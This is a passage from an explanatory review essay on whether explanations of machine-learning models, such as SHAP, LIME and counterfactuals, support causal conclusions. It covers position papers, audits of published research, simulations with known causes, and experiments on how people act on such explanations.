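Freiesleben and colleagues describe a more practical version of the same idea. Researchers can train on data from several environments, including some in which people have intervened, and look for a model that remains accurate in all of them. If they succeed, an explanation of how interventions affect the prediction also describes how they affect the real outcome. This method requires data from interventions, which hospitals and banks usually don't have.

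### Two views of what explanations are for

Two position papers from 2026 draw opposite lessons from these difficulties, although the computer scientist Amir-Hossein Karimi contributed to both. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh and colleagues sort the possible confusions into four cells:

| | Explanations of the model | Explanations of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | A correct account of what causes what inside the model | A correct account of causes inside the model, with the false implication that they are also causes in the world |
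| Correlational relationships | A correlation inside the model, with the false claim that it is causal | A correlation inside the model, offered as an explanation of a real phenomenon |

Only the top-left cell contains a success. The table has no place for an explanation that is right about causes in the world, like the partial dependence of reading on shoe size once the child's age is an input to the model. Afroogh and colleagues are more careful in the text, where they allow stronger claims when there is evidence of causal structure and of robustness across environments. But they stress that such evidence is hard to get for deep learning with many features, and they deny that causal techniques "fix" explainable AI.

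Their best argument is that developers promote explanations to doctors and regulators as a reason to trust a system, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what causes the disease. If the explanation can't provide that, calling it an explanation invites the wrong inference. They would keep the same tools under the name "model-centered interpretability", for developers who want to debug a model. Everyone else would rely on experts who have tested the system's outputs. They compare this to the use of acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

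The comparison with acetaminophen supports stricter testing than checking predictions. Doctors trust the drug because clinical trials, which test interventions, showed what happens when people take it. Comparing the pneumonia model's predictions with recorded deaths would not have exposed the asthma problem.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that because explainable AI is a scientific field, and scientific fields deal with real phenomena, its explanations must be grounded in the world. But an explanation of the model alone can meet that requirement, because the model is also real. A correct account of how a bank's model works is an empirical finding about the model, even if we learn nothing from it about why people default.

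In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) proposes making explanations causal. Karimi argues that explanation methods can be checked against the true causal model of the relevant system, whereas many researchers think the methods often disagree because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The proposal is attractive because facts could then settle some arguments that are now matters of taste. For example, LIME varies the inputs independently, and someone with a causal model of the features can predict when this will produce impossible cases and unreliable explanations.

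Karimi supports the position with two theorems about six questions, ranging from what generates the data to why a decision would differ if the input were different. One theorem states that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, and the other that it is necessary. Sufficiency follows almost directly from Karimi's definition of an accurate and complete answer as the one the true causal model gives.

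Necessity depends on the assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the questions, which directly implies that a wrong model answers at least one of them incorrectly. The assumption isn't true of causal models in general. For example, if N follows a bell curve centred on zero, the equations Y = X + N and Y = X − N are different but give the same answers about the data, every intervention and every counterfactual.

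Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which nobody can build but gives researchers a target. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means the theorems add little to the case for adopting it.

Karimi's proof also conflates the model with the world. One of the six questions is how the model transforms inputs into outputs. To show that answering it requires causal knowledge, Karimi cites hidden confounders and the possibility that Y causes X. Those are obstacles to learning how X affects the real outcome. As Watson notes, they don't arise for a fixed, deterministic model that researchers can run as often as they like. Elsewhere, Karimi separates the model's causal structure from the world's, and describes research on how neural networks work internally as exact causal discovery on the model's computation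 graph.

Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. So both papers agree that an ordinary explanation doesn't justify a causal claim about the world. They differ mainly in that Afroogh and colleagues would drop the claim, while Karimi would try to justify it, if necessary with a partial causal model.

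The back-door result favours Karimi's practical advice over the necessity theorem. An analyst can interpret one partial dependence curve causally if the model predicts well where it matters and the analyst knows that the other features block the confounding paths and are not effects of the feature in question. The analyst doesn't need the equations for every variable or the distribution of every source of noise. There may be good grounds for believing that the other features meet these conditions, especially if the feature in question is randomised, even when the analyst knows very little about how the rest of the system works.

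## How published research uses explanations, and simulations that test the practice

A causal conclusion needs support from outside the explanation, such as randomisation or good knowledge of the confounders. Researchers are better placed than most readers to know this, and their papers show how they describe their explanations. Checking whether those descriptions are true is harder, because the true causes in real datasets are rarely known. Several researchers have therefore used simulated data, where they set the causes themselves, to test the practice of drawing causal conclusions from explanations.

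### A count of business papers

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found a growing trend of using explanations of models to draw conclusions about the data. In a revised version, which covers papers up to January 2026, they found that 42.5% of the papers did this.

An author can turn a claim about a model into a claim about the world by leaving out one word. "Slow delivery lowers the predicted customer rating" describes a model. Without "predicted", the sentence describes customers, and a manager might spend money on faster vans because of it. The shorter sentence also reads better, so some authors may write it without intending to claim anything more.

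Ragodos and colleagues included both causal claims and claims of association in the 42.5%. Both kinds of claim go beyond the model, but an association is much easier to defend. An author who thinks that slow delivery goes with low ratings can compare the ratings of fast and slow deliveries in the same dataset. If any of the counted papers claimed only an association, the share with an unsupported causal claim is lower than 42.5%, but we can't tell from the figure how much lower.

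A count of wording also can't establish what the authors believed, and a claim that goes beyond the model may still be true. But other researchers and managers mostly have only the wording to go on, so the count is informative about what they read.

Ragodos and colleagues also ran simulations to test how well SHAP and LIME recover the true effects of features on an outcome. They generated data with known effects, explained models trained on those data, and compared the explanations with the known effects. They also studied what made the agreement better or worse. They concluded that inferring facts about the data from these explanations is often inappropriate.

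None of the simulated datasets had a hidden confounder, so the disagreements must have had other sources. The simulations were also an easier test of the explanations than most real business data would be, because a company's records rarely include everything that influences both its decisions and its customers.

They proposed several remedies but still reached that conclusion. One remedy is to average explanations, but the main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether averaging makes the direction of the effects more accurate. Bensmail's work on gene panels suggests that the average also depends on which models the analyst included.

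The count and the simulations cannot be combined to estimate how many published claims are wrong, because nobody has measured how closely the simulated datasets resemble those in the counted papers.

### Brain regions that predict sex

*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes a similar habit in neuroscience. The fallacy is to use a model optimised for prediction to explain a phenomenon, without considering what was lost in the optimisation. Del Giudice uses "explanation" broadly, to include patterns of association as well as causes.

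One problem is that regularisation deliberately biases a model. Some forms of it assume that most features have no effect. A model trained this way often predicts well even when the assumption is false, so its accuracy is not evidence that only a few features matter.

Del Giudice's clearest example is a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell men from women by the shape of the cerebral cortex. It was right 97% of the time. They then used its weights to say where the main differences between male and female brains lie, and their map showed a few scattered regions. But their method favours solutions with few regions, and they didn't discuss the possibility that it could have produced a sparse map even if the differences were spread across the whole cortex.

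A reader's likely mistake is to assume that the regions left off the map are the same in both sexes. This is the same error as concluding from the Titanic rule list that class made no difference to men. Nobody would conclude from the map that a large frontal lobe makes a person male.

Other researchers made the opposite inference. Eliot and colleagues reviewed about a dozen studies that had predicted sex from the brain, and found that the most important features varied from study to study. They took this as a challenge to the idea that a particular set of features distinguishes male from female brains. Del Giudice objects that equally accurate models often rely on different features even when the underlying differences are stable, as with the two Titanic rule lists. The variation between studies is therefore poor evidence for or against stable sex differences in the brain.

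In a preprint, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues made the same inference from a single dataset. They trained five kinds of classifier on the same people. All five were 86% to 90% accurate, but the importance of each brain region varied a great deal between them. They concluded that universal male and female brain types "do not seem to really exist". After reading an early version of Del Giudice's article, they acknowledged the problem in their published paper and partly revised their analysis.

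Del Giudice is careful to say that a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. Luo and colleagues may have named the right regions, and Eliot and colleagues may be right about brain types. (Much of the classifiers' accuracy comes from total brain volume, and it typically falls from above 90% to between 60% and 70% when researchers control for that.)

Two of the studies avoided the fallacy. Anderson and colleagues used their classifiers only to classify, and mapped the differences between the sexes with a separate descriptive analysis. Sepehrband and colleagues fitted one model for prediction and a conventional one for description, then compared them. The two models gave mostly similar results, but several regions were useful for prediction without differing significantly between the sexes.

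Del Giudice calls the fallacy ubiquitous in scientific uses of machine learning. The examples show that experienced researchers commit it and that reviewers let it through, but Del Giudice chose them to illustrate the argument, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

### Two papers that state the limit

Some authors tell readers that SHAP values are not causal effects, but two papers from 2026 suggest that this distinction is easier to state than to maintain.

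*EngageTriBoost* (Cho, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,673 American college students at elevated risk of suicide who had been offered online counselling. Only 37.5% logged in. The researchers trained models on 108 answers from a survey taken beforehand to predict who would log in and who would write to a counsellor, then explained the predictions with SHAP.

The paper states in its results section that SHAP values "reflect associations rather than causal effects". That section keeps to this, though awkwardly, reporting for example that suicidal thoughts showed "positive SHAP attribution toward login predictions". The discussion restates the same finding as signs of emotional distress having "positively influenced login", and suggests that distressed students were passively seeking support. The limitations paragraph repeats that SHAP explains associations, but the conclusion returns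 to "factors influencing engagement" and promises actionable insights.

The pattern could have other explanations. Students who are willing to report suicidal thoughts in a survey may also be more willing to try an online counsellor, in which case openness would explain both the answer and the login. Openness could also explain why students who perceived more stigma logged in less. A university that assumed stigma itself reduced logins might pay for a campaign against stigma and get fewer extra logins than it hoped for.

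The data came from a trial that randomised who was offered the counselling, but everyone in this analysis had been offered it. The trial did not randomise distress or stigma, so its randomisation does not remove confounding from estimates of their effects.

The claims of association also have a problem. The model's AUC was 0.67 for predicting logins but 0.52 for predicting messages, about what guessing would achieve. Its accuracy on messages was 84%, but most students never wrote one, so a model can be accurate without distinguishing the students who did. A faithful explanation of a model that has learned almost nothing about who writes messages is weak evidence even about who writes them. Cho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that persistent sadness predicted writing messages and relate it to a deeper need to communicate.

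The second paper, *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), is more disciplined about causation. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues predicted whether pupils on an online tutoring platform would answer their next question correctly, using two datasets, the larger of which covers 2.6 million answers. Most of their 13 features summarise a pupil's earlier work, but they warn that the fact that a feature comes first in time "does not establish that any feature exerts a causal influence on learning". When they ask whether important features have an influence, they mean an influence on the predictions. They also describe their examples of individual pupils as illustrations, not validated recommendations.

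They tested their explanations unusually thoroughly. The ranking of features was almost identical across different splits of the pupils, random seeds and two ways of computing SHAP values, with rank correlations between 0.989 and 1. Removing the top features and retraining the model reduced its accuracy more than removing features at random. These results are good reasons to trust the ranking as a description of the model, but neither test measures what would help a pupil.

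Even so, the introduction implies more than the method can show. It says that good teaching support requires identifying the processes that "drive student outcomes", and that an opaque probability doesn't identify them. A teacher could reasonably infer that a SHAP explanation does.

Problem difficulty, measured by how often other pupils solved the problem, was the top-ranked feature in both datasets. The causal reading is probably correct here, since a pupil given an easier problem is more likely to solve it. But the model predicts correct answers, while the teacher wants pupils to learn. Setting easier problems would raise the number of correct answers without teaching the pupils anything.

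### A cause that the best model ignores

In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) tested the weaker claim that a feature's importance shows whether it is related to the outcome. Vowels lists psychology, genetics, epidemiology and drug discovery among the fields where researchers use explanations for this purpose, and discloses having done so too. *Psychological Methods* published the study in 2024 as *Trying to outrun causality with machine learning*.

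Vowels simulated two datasets of 10,000 cases, each with eight features and an outcome Y. In the first, the features were independent and each had an effect of 1 on Y. Linear regression, a random forest and a neural network all correctly gave the features roughly equal importance.

The features in the second dataset affect each other. Writing each N for a separate source of noise, the equations are:

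- K = A + N₁
- X = C − 2A + N₂
- F = 3X + N₃
- D = −2X + N₄
- G = D + N₅
- Y = 2K − D + N₆
- H = 0.5Y + N₇

Vowels was interested in X. Raising X by one lowers D by two, which raises Y by two, so the effect of X on Y is 2. The correlation between X and Y is 0.92, and the other seven features all have correlations with Y of at least 0.59 in absolute value.

With all eight features as inputs, the linear regression had large weights on K and H, a smaller one on D, and weights near zero on X and the rest. K, D and H also had the largest SHAP values in the neural network. In the random forest, only H had notable importance, and H is an effect of Y. A researcher using any of the three models to look for the causes of Y would have discarded X.

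The equations are simple enough to show why. There are two separate ways to estimate Y. One is 2K − D, which misses only the noise N₆. The other is 2H, which misses only twice the noise N₇. With the amounts of noise that Vowels chose, both estimates have a squared error of 0.04, so the best prediction is their average:

Ŷ = 0.5(2K − D) + 0.5(2H) = K − 0.5D + H

X affects Y only through D, so it adds nothing once D is an input. Vowels then removed features one after another and retrained the models. The same reasoning gives the best possible predictor at each stage:

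| Features removed | Best predictor | Weight on X | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | K − 0.5D + H | 0 | 0.02 |
| H | 2K − D | 0 | 0.04 |
| H and D | 2K + X − 0.5G | 1 | 0.165 |
| H, D and G | 2K + 2X | 2 | 0.29 |

Only the last model gives X its true effect, but its error is the largest, more than fourteen times that of the first. Choosing the most accurate model would therefore mean choosing the worst one for learning about X. This is a simple example of Del Giudice's trade-off, and it arises here with unlimited data and no deliberate bias.

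A weight of zero doesn't show whether a variable affects Y. In the first model, X and F both have a weight of zero and a correlation with Y above 0.9, but changing X by one changes Y by two, while changing F has no effect on Y. Even the last model, which is right about X and K, gives no weight to C, although raising C by one also raises Y by two.

The regression and the neural network behaved as the equations predict, but the random forest puzzled Vowels. Without H, the forest ranked C and D highest instead of K and D, and its later rankings were also hard to predict.

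The choice of C and D makes sense because together they predict Y well. The formula C − 0.5D has a squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.04 for the best formula and about 7 for always guessing the average. A forest splits the data on one feature at a time, and C correlates more strongly with Y (0.76) than K does (−0.59), so splitting on C probably reduces the error sooner. If so, the forest found a different and nearly as good way to predict Y, and its ranking reflects how it searches.

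Vowels concludes that explanations can't reliably reveal even correlations, and recommends using mutual information to measure the association between each feature and the outcome directly. Mutual information is zero only if the two are independent, so it can detect nonlinear relationships. It would have shown that all eight features, including X, were associated with the outcome.

That is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a feature, but it doesn't identify causes. It would make F look as important as X, and it would be more misleading about K. Raising K by one raises Y by two, yet K and Y have a correlation of −0.59 because A raises K and also lowers X. Someone relying on this correlation would lower K to raise Y, and Y would fall.

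Vowels also tried an algorithm that infers a causal diagram from patterns of independence in the data. The diagram was nearly right, but it had one wrong link and did not show the direction of some links. Vowels notes that such results depend heavily on a setting the analyst must choose.

A simulation like this one proves that a practice can fail under realistic conditions. Vowels considers the second structure plausible for real data, and chains, common causes and effects among the inputs are ordinary. But one person wrote both sets of equations, and explanations were fine under one and misleading under the other, so a researcher can't use the experiment to predict which result a new dataset will give.

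### A subscription business with known causes

The documentation of the SHAP software includes a warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who helped to invent SHAP. Its worked example is an imaginary company that wants to know which customers will renew a subscription.

The researchers simulated 10,000 customers and trained a model on eight features with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Two other variables affected renewal but were hidden from the model: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into. Because the simulation's code specifies every cause, the researchers could plot each feature's SHAP values against its true effect.

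| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | What corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive, about the same size | No correction needed |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Leaving out a feature that the calls affect |
| Advertising | Positive | None | A causal estimator |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Nothing in the records |
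| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Nothing in the records |

The explanation reflected the economy's causal effect correctly because the economy was unrelated to every other factor that affected the outcome, measured or not. Dillon and colleagues say such features are uncommon outside experiments.

The model's inputs included both the number of sales calls and the number of all interactions with the customer, which equals the sales calls plus an occasional extra contact. The two numbers are identical for about 82% of customers, so the model could use either, and most of the credit went to interactions rather than sales calls. A model trained on sales calls alone recovered their full effect. This worked because the simulation assigns calls at random, whereas staff at a real company would probably call some kinds of customer more than others.

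The advertising error is the most instructive because it sounds like common sense that advertising increases renewals. If a report claimed that bug reports increase renewals, an engineer would find it absurd and someone would look into it. Dillon and colleagues point out that the company might have discovered the advertising mistake only after spending the money.

In the simulation, the company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily and to those whose renewal comes soon after an upgrade. Both groups would renew more often anyway. Advertising spend therefore combines information about two real causes of renewal in a single number, which a program that penalises complex models can use in place of both.

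The company has recorded both causes, so a causal estimator can correct for them. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the other features, and subtract its prediction from the actual advertising.
2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same features, and subtract its prediction from the actual renewal.
3. Estimate how the leftover renewal varies with the leftover advertising.

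In the simplest version, the third step fits a model whose only feature is the leftover advertising and finds that feature's weight. If heavy users get more advertising and also renew more often, the first two steps remove the link this creates between advertising and renewal. Any remaining relationship comes from differences in advertising that the other features don't explain. For the simulated company, there was no evidence with this method that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85).

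That is the right answer, but the test was easier than it sounds. Once usage and the time since the last upgrade are fixed, advertising varies only through a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, so the data contain little information about what happens when a company advertises much more to the same customer. Failing to find an effect isn't evidence that there is none, and we know the true effect is zero only because the code sets it to zero.

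Both methods failed on discounts. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested, and those customers often leave. According to the code, a customer whose need for the product is −1 gets an average discount of 31%, and one whose need is +1 gets 19%. The smaller discount lowers the second customer's log odds of renewing by about 0.04, but the greater need raises the log odds by about 2.5. Anyone who can't observe need will therefore see that customers with smaller discounts renew more often.

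Double machine learning also estimated a large negative effect of discounts, even after adjusting for all the other features. The method subtracts from discounts and renewals only what the recorded features predict. The company hasn't recorded how much customers need the product, so need still affects what is left of both, and the two remain correlated.

The same hidden need explains why customers who report bugs renew more often. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. In the simulation, running into a bug slightly reduces the chance of renewal, and reporting it makes no difference. The SHAP values correctly show that the model predicts more renewals among customers who report bugs, which is what the finance department needs for a revenue forecast.

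When an analyst doesn't know whether a related feature is a confounder or an effect, Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting for it is generally safer. They reason that adjusting for too much tends to hide real effects, while adjusting for too little tends to produce false ones. The rule has exceptions, such as the earlier example of scholarships for pupils who are poor or talented, where adjusting for the scholarship made useless tutoring look helpful.

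Their example has the same limit as any simulation, since they chose equations that would illustrate each problem. Unlike a count of wording, though, it shows specific errors that can arise in a business that looks entirely normal. The explanation gave the wrong direction for the effect of discounts and showed an effect of advertising where there was none. An analyst with a good causal method and the same records could have corrected only one of the two errors.

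### Testing an explanation as a hypothesis

Researchers can still use explanations to propose hypotheses and then test them, as Ragodos and colleagues recommend and much as Lipton suggested in 2016, though the value of this advice depends on the test.

In a small but complete example from Padi and colleagues, the hypothesis concerned their own data processing. SHAP assigned 36% of all credit in an early version of their model to the difficulty of the skill a question tested. The model's AUC on new pupils had also fallen from about 0.77 to 0.63, and removing the top features didn't harm the model in the way expected if the ranking were faithful.

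They traced the problem to how they had measured difficulty. For each answer, they had calculated the share of the other answers on the same skill that were correct. Suppose a skill has 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. For a wrong answer, the share is 70 of the other 99, or 70.7%, while for a correct answer it is 69 of 99, or 69.7%. The model could therefore use this small difference to infer whether a pupil had been right, which was useless for new pupils.

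The explanation was faithful, since the model did depend on this feature. A reader who took it as a finding about pupils would have greatly overestimated how much the tested skill matters. Padi and colleagues split the training answers into five groups and calculated each answer's difficulty score only from the other four groups. Right and wrong answers on the same skill within a group then had the same score, so the score no longer revealed whether an answer was right. When they retrained the model, the problem disappeared. This experiment was decisive because they controlled every step between the data and the model.

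Hypotheses about people are harder to test. The simplest option is to look for the same pattern in new data. Del Giudice suggests this general kind of follow-up for the brain regions that helped Sepehrband and colleagues' classifier but didn't differ between the sexes. These regions might be part of a complex pattern that a conventional analysis misses, or they might be suppressors.

Checking an explanation against new data guards against patterns that arose by chance, but not against confounding, because the confounder is usually present in the new data too. If the subscription company checked its explanation against next year's customers, the sales staff would still be giving the largest discounts to the least interested people, and discounts would again appear to drive customers away. The company could repeat the check every year and grow more confident of a false conclusion. Suppressors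 would likewise help a classifier in a second group of brains for the same reason as in the first.

To test the causal claim, the company would have to offer discounts regardless of need. It could do this by lottery, so that keen and reluctant customers are equally likely to get one. Dillon and colleagues also mention methods for when a company can't fully randomise, such as comparing customers just above and just below a revenue threshold that qualifies them for a discount.

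The company would need to include several thousand customers in the lottery to distinguish the discount's effect from luck, because under the simulation's equations even a 50% discount raises a customer's chance of renewing by at most about four percentage points.

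## Experiments on what readers conclude from explanations

To learn what readers believe, researchers have to give people explanations and then question them, because counting the claims in published papers only shows how authors describe their models. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) is the most direct test of the causal misreading. Tešić and Hahn described a salary predictor to members of the public and asked them what a friend should do to earn more.

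### Advice for Tom

In their first experiment, 93 adults in the UK and Ireland imagined that a good friend, Tom, wanted a higher salary. Tešić and Hahn divided them at random into three groups:

- The control group (30 people) read that a range of factors are related to a higher salary.
- The prediction group (31) read that an AI system uses such factors to predict whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year, and that it predicted Tom earned less.
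- The explanation group (32) read the same and also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor.

The explanations covered nine factors. An advanced degree and the choice between public and private sector plausibly affect pay. An office plant and a smart watch have no obvious connection with it. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse flat are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two were hours of sleep and frequent skiing. All the explanations followed the same pattern. For example, one began "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" and ended with a salary of at least £30,000.

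For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees with that factor to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated whether they would recommend the factor to Tom "with the hope of increasing his salary". The expectation rating measures belief in an association, and Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation rating to measure causal belief.

The explanation group recommended the factors more strongly than the other two groups did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), while the prediction and control groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.74). Both groups that read about the AI system expected the factors to be more strongly linked to salary than the control group did, but the explanation and prediction groups did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have made people more willing to act on a factor without making them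 think it was a better predictor.

The groups gave similar recommendations about the degree and the sector (p = 0.12), probably because most people already thought these affected pay. The difference between the groups came from the other seven factors, including the plant.

### Why a counterfactual suggests a cause

Tešić and Hahn expected this result because psychologists had found that people often judge causes by imagining alternatives. In one study they cite, a runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses the race. People blamed the painkiller more if the runner could have taken one without that side effect than if the alternative would have been just as tiring.

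A counterfactual explanation gives the reader this kind of comparison directly. It describes the prediction, but a reader who forgets the words "the AI system would have predicted" is left with a causal claim about salaries. It also names something Tom could change, which makes it sound like advice. Tešić and Hahn cite a study by Warren, Keane and Byrne as evidence that such explanations encourage people to interpret a system's features causally.

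*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared counterfactual explanations with causal "because" explanations in four experiments with 731 people. The explanations concerned an AI system's decisions about either a familiar subject, drink-driving, or an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. People found counterfactuals more helpful than "because" explanations, but counterfactuals didn't help them predict the system's decisions any more accurately. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy more when people made the decisions themselves.

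Celar and Byrne think counterfactuals are more informative because they lead people to keep more possibilities in mind. Their results also show that people use explanations of a system's decisions when making their own. This is sensible when the system is right, as it was in those two experiments. But Celar and Byrne measured the accuracy of decisions, not beliefs about what would happen if somebody changed a feature, so their results don't establish which form of explanation leads to more causal mistakes.

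Researchers who study causes usually have a theory of the subject to check a counterfactual against. Shmueli and colleagues point out that there is no obvious equivalent for a model that predicts loan default. Readers have to rely on what they already know, and Tom's advisers knew a good deal about salaries. Tešić and Hahn didn't test unfamiliar subjects, but they expect the effect to be at least as large there, because the explanations consistently raised recommendations for factors that people thought only weakly related to pay.

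### Objections to the salary experiment

The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an eta squared of 0.03, meaning that a person's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in recommendations.

That figure also casts doubt on the p-values. For the kind of test they used, the usual formula is

η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

where H is the test statistic (27), k is the number of groups (3) and n is the number of observations. With one observation for each of the 93 people, the formula gives 0.28. It gives 0.03 if n is 837, the total number of ratings. The test therefore appears to have treated nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine different people. Anyone who tends to give high ratings would then count nine times, which usually makes p-values too small. Tešić and Hahn first tried a model that allows for differences between people, but abandoned it because the ratings did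 not fit its assumptions. They have published their data, so somebody else could average each person's ratings and repeat the test.

The AI system was also invented. According to its explanations, any one of nine changes would have altered the prediction, but in a real system that could happen only if Tom were very close to the threshold. Since there was no real model or dataset, the recommendations can't be compared with the factors' true effects.

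Some increase in the recommendations might have been reasonable. If adding a plant to Tom's record changes the prediction, then plants are probably associated with higher pay even among otherwise similar people, which is weak evidence that plants raise pay. Tešić and Hahn call the change in belief unjustified, but their design can't distinguish a sensible small adjustment from a mistake. The best evidence for their view is that the expectation ratings did not reliably rise, though they should have if people were reasoning this way.

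Participants may also have been trying to please the researchers, who told them that a plant would have changed the prediction, then asked whether Tom should get one. In ordinary conversation, people would assume the statement was relevant to the question. Recommending a plant to an imaginary friend also costs nothing, so the ratings may overstate people's willingness to spend their own money on one.

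### A note about correlations

In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn assigned 271 people to six groups of about 45. Three groups repeated the first experiment. The other three did the same task but also read an "important note". The explanation group's version began "AI systems learn correlations in data". It went on to say that a factor's correlation with higher salary did not make it a cause, and that the explanations were about these correlations.

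The appendix to the preprint by Tešić and Hahn gives p-values for every pair of groups. These are the main ones for the recommendations:

| Groups compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and control | 0.74 | < 0.001 |
| Explanation and control | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Explanation and prediction | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Explanation with the note and without it | – | 0.01 |
| Explanation with the note and prediction without it | – | 0.63 |
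| Explanation with the note and control without it | – | < 0.001 |

(The main text gives 0.02 for the comparison between prediction and control, but in the appendix that figure belongs to explanation and prediction.)

The note lowered the recommendations of people who saw explanations to about the level of the prediction-only group. But this time the prediction alone had raised recommendations above the control group's, and the note did not reliably change that (p = 0.39). People who read the explanations and the note still recommended the factors more strongly than people who had never heard of the AI system. So the note may have removed the explanations' added effect, but participants still seemed to treat the system's use of a factor as a reason to act on it.

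The difference between explanation and prediction was also less clear than before. If the test again counted every rating separately, a corrected analysis might find no reliable difference. No independent team appears to have published a replication since.

Part of the note's effect could also come from participants wanting to please the researchers, since a page headed "Important note" makes the preferred answer fairly obvious. However, the control group's note, which said that correlation does not imply causation, made no reliable difference to recommendations (p = 0.63). This suggests that participants weren't simply lowering their ratings whenever they saw a warning, although the control group's ratings may have had less room to fall.

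Participants read the note on a separate page, got a reminder before the questions and finished the study in under nine minutes on average. Tešić and Hahn did not test anyone later. Their result therefore supports putting a warning next to each explanation, but it is little evidence of whether a warning works when a doctor or loan officer reads it once during training.

### Borrowers and flats

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, paid participants according to how well they decided, so they had a reason to act on what they believed. In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. The investor starts with 10 units and can keep them or lend them to a stranger. An investor who lends ends up with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. The investor sees ten of the borrower's traits, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

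Everyone first made decisions about ten borrowers alone, then made 20 more with an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. One group also saw a LIME explanation, a set of coloured bars showing how much each trait contributed to the prediction. Finally, everyone decided about the same ten borrowers again without help. Bauer and colleagues used the decisions to estimate how much weight people gave each trait.

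The bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against repayment, and patience in favour of it. Agreeableness, the trait people had relied on most, hardly affected the model's predictions. While the bars were visible, people gave competitiveness more than three times its original weight and cut the weight on agreeableness by 45%. After the bars disappeared, they still gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight but went back to relying on agreeableness. Showing people predictions without explanations had no reliable lasting effect on the weights.

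The explanations made people's decisions worse. With the AI's help, people who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only predictions. In the final stage, without help, the figures were 56.5% and 62.7%. The problem was mainly with very competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw explanations refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for the other group. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, so these people were in effect counting it twice, which is a mistake about the model. In the final stage there was no prediction to overrule, so their lower willingness to lend to competitive people reflects a changed belief about borrowers.

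The second study tested 153 experts from the German property industry. They estimated asking prices per square metre for flats that differed only in location (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after the main task, the experts used sliders to show how much they thought each attribute added to or took away from the price. During the task, some worked alone, some saw an AI system's price predictions, and some saw predictions with SHAP values in euros. Judging by the number of recorded beliefs, 59 experts saw the SHAP values.

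Those 59 changed their slider settings by €299 on average. The experts who worked alone changed theirs by €166 and those who saw only predictions by €165, so a good part of the movement was just people giving a slightly different answer the second time. Bauer and colleagues describe learning from an explanation with the formula

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

By the study's estimate, seeing explanations shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the earlier belief to the explanation. For example, if explanations have a weight of 1 − a = 0.25, an expert who thought that a high Green vote added €100 and then saw explanations averaging €650 would end up at about €240.

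The experts learned more from explanations that agreed with them about whether an attribute raises or lowers the price. When they had been confident in a belief, they gave the explanation an estimated weight of about 0.45 if it agreed and 0.15 if it didn't. When they had been less confident, the weights didn't reliably differ. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it could also be partly reasonable, because someone who knows a market well and is unsure about a new system has grounds to doubt it when it contradicts them. The doctors who correctly rejected the rule that asthma lowers risk did much the same.

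At the end, each expert priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, without any help:

| Share of Green voters | No help earlier | Predictions earlier | Predictions and explanations earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €652 and a low share subtracted about €613, a gap of €1,265. Experts who had seen these explanations then put a gap of €2,952 between high-share and low-share districts in Chemnitz, where Bauer and colleagues say the pattern does not exist. Each of these averages comes from a small group, and the evidence for districts with many Green voters is weak (p < 0.1). The explanations also did not reliably change the overall accuracy of the price estimates.

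Neither study measured causal belief. The investment game measured how much weight people gave to a trait, and the property study measured how much the experts thought an attribute contributed to a price. A valuer can reasonably add €650 for a district with many Green voters because such districts tend to be desirable, without thinking that prices would rise if more residents voted Green. The results show that readers learn something about the world from an explanation and retain it for at least the rest of the session after the explanation is gone. But they may have learned only an association, and the error in Chemnitz was to apply it to a city where it did not hold.

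### Reading too much into a faithful explanation

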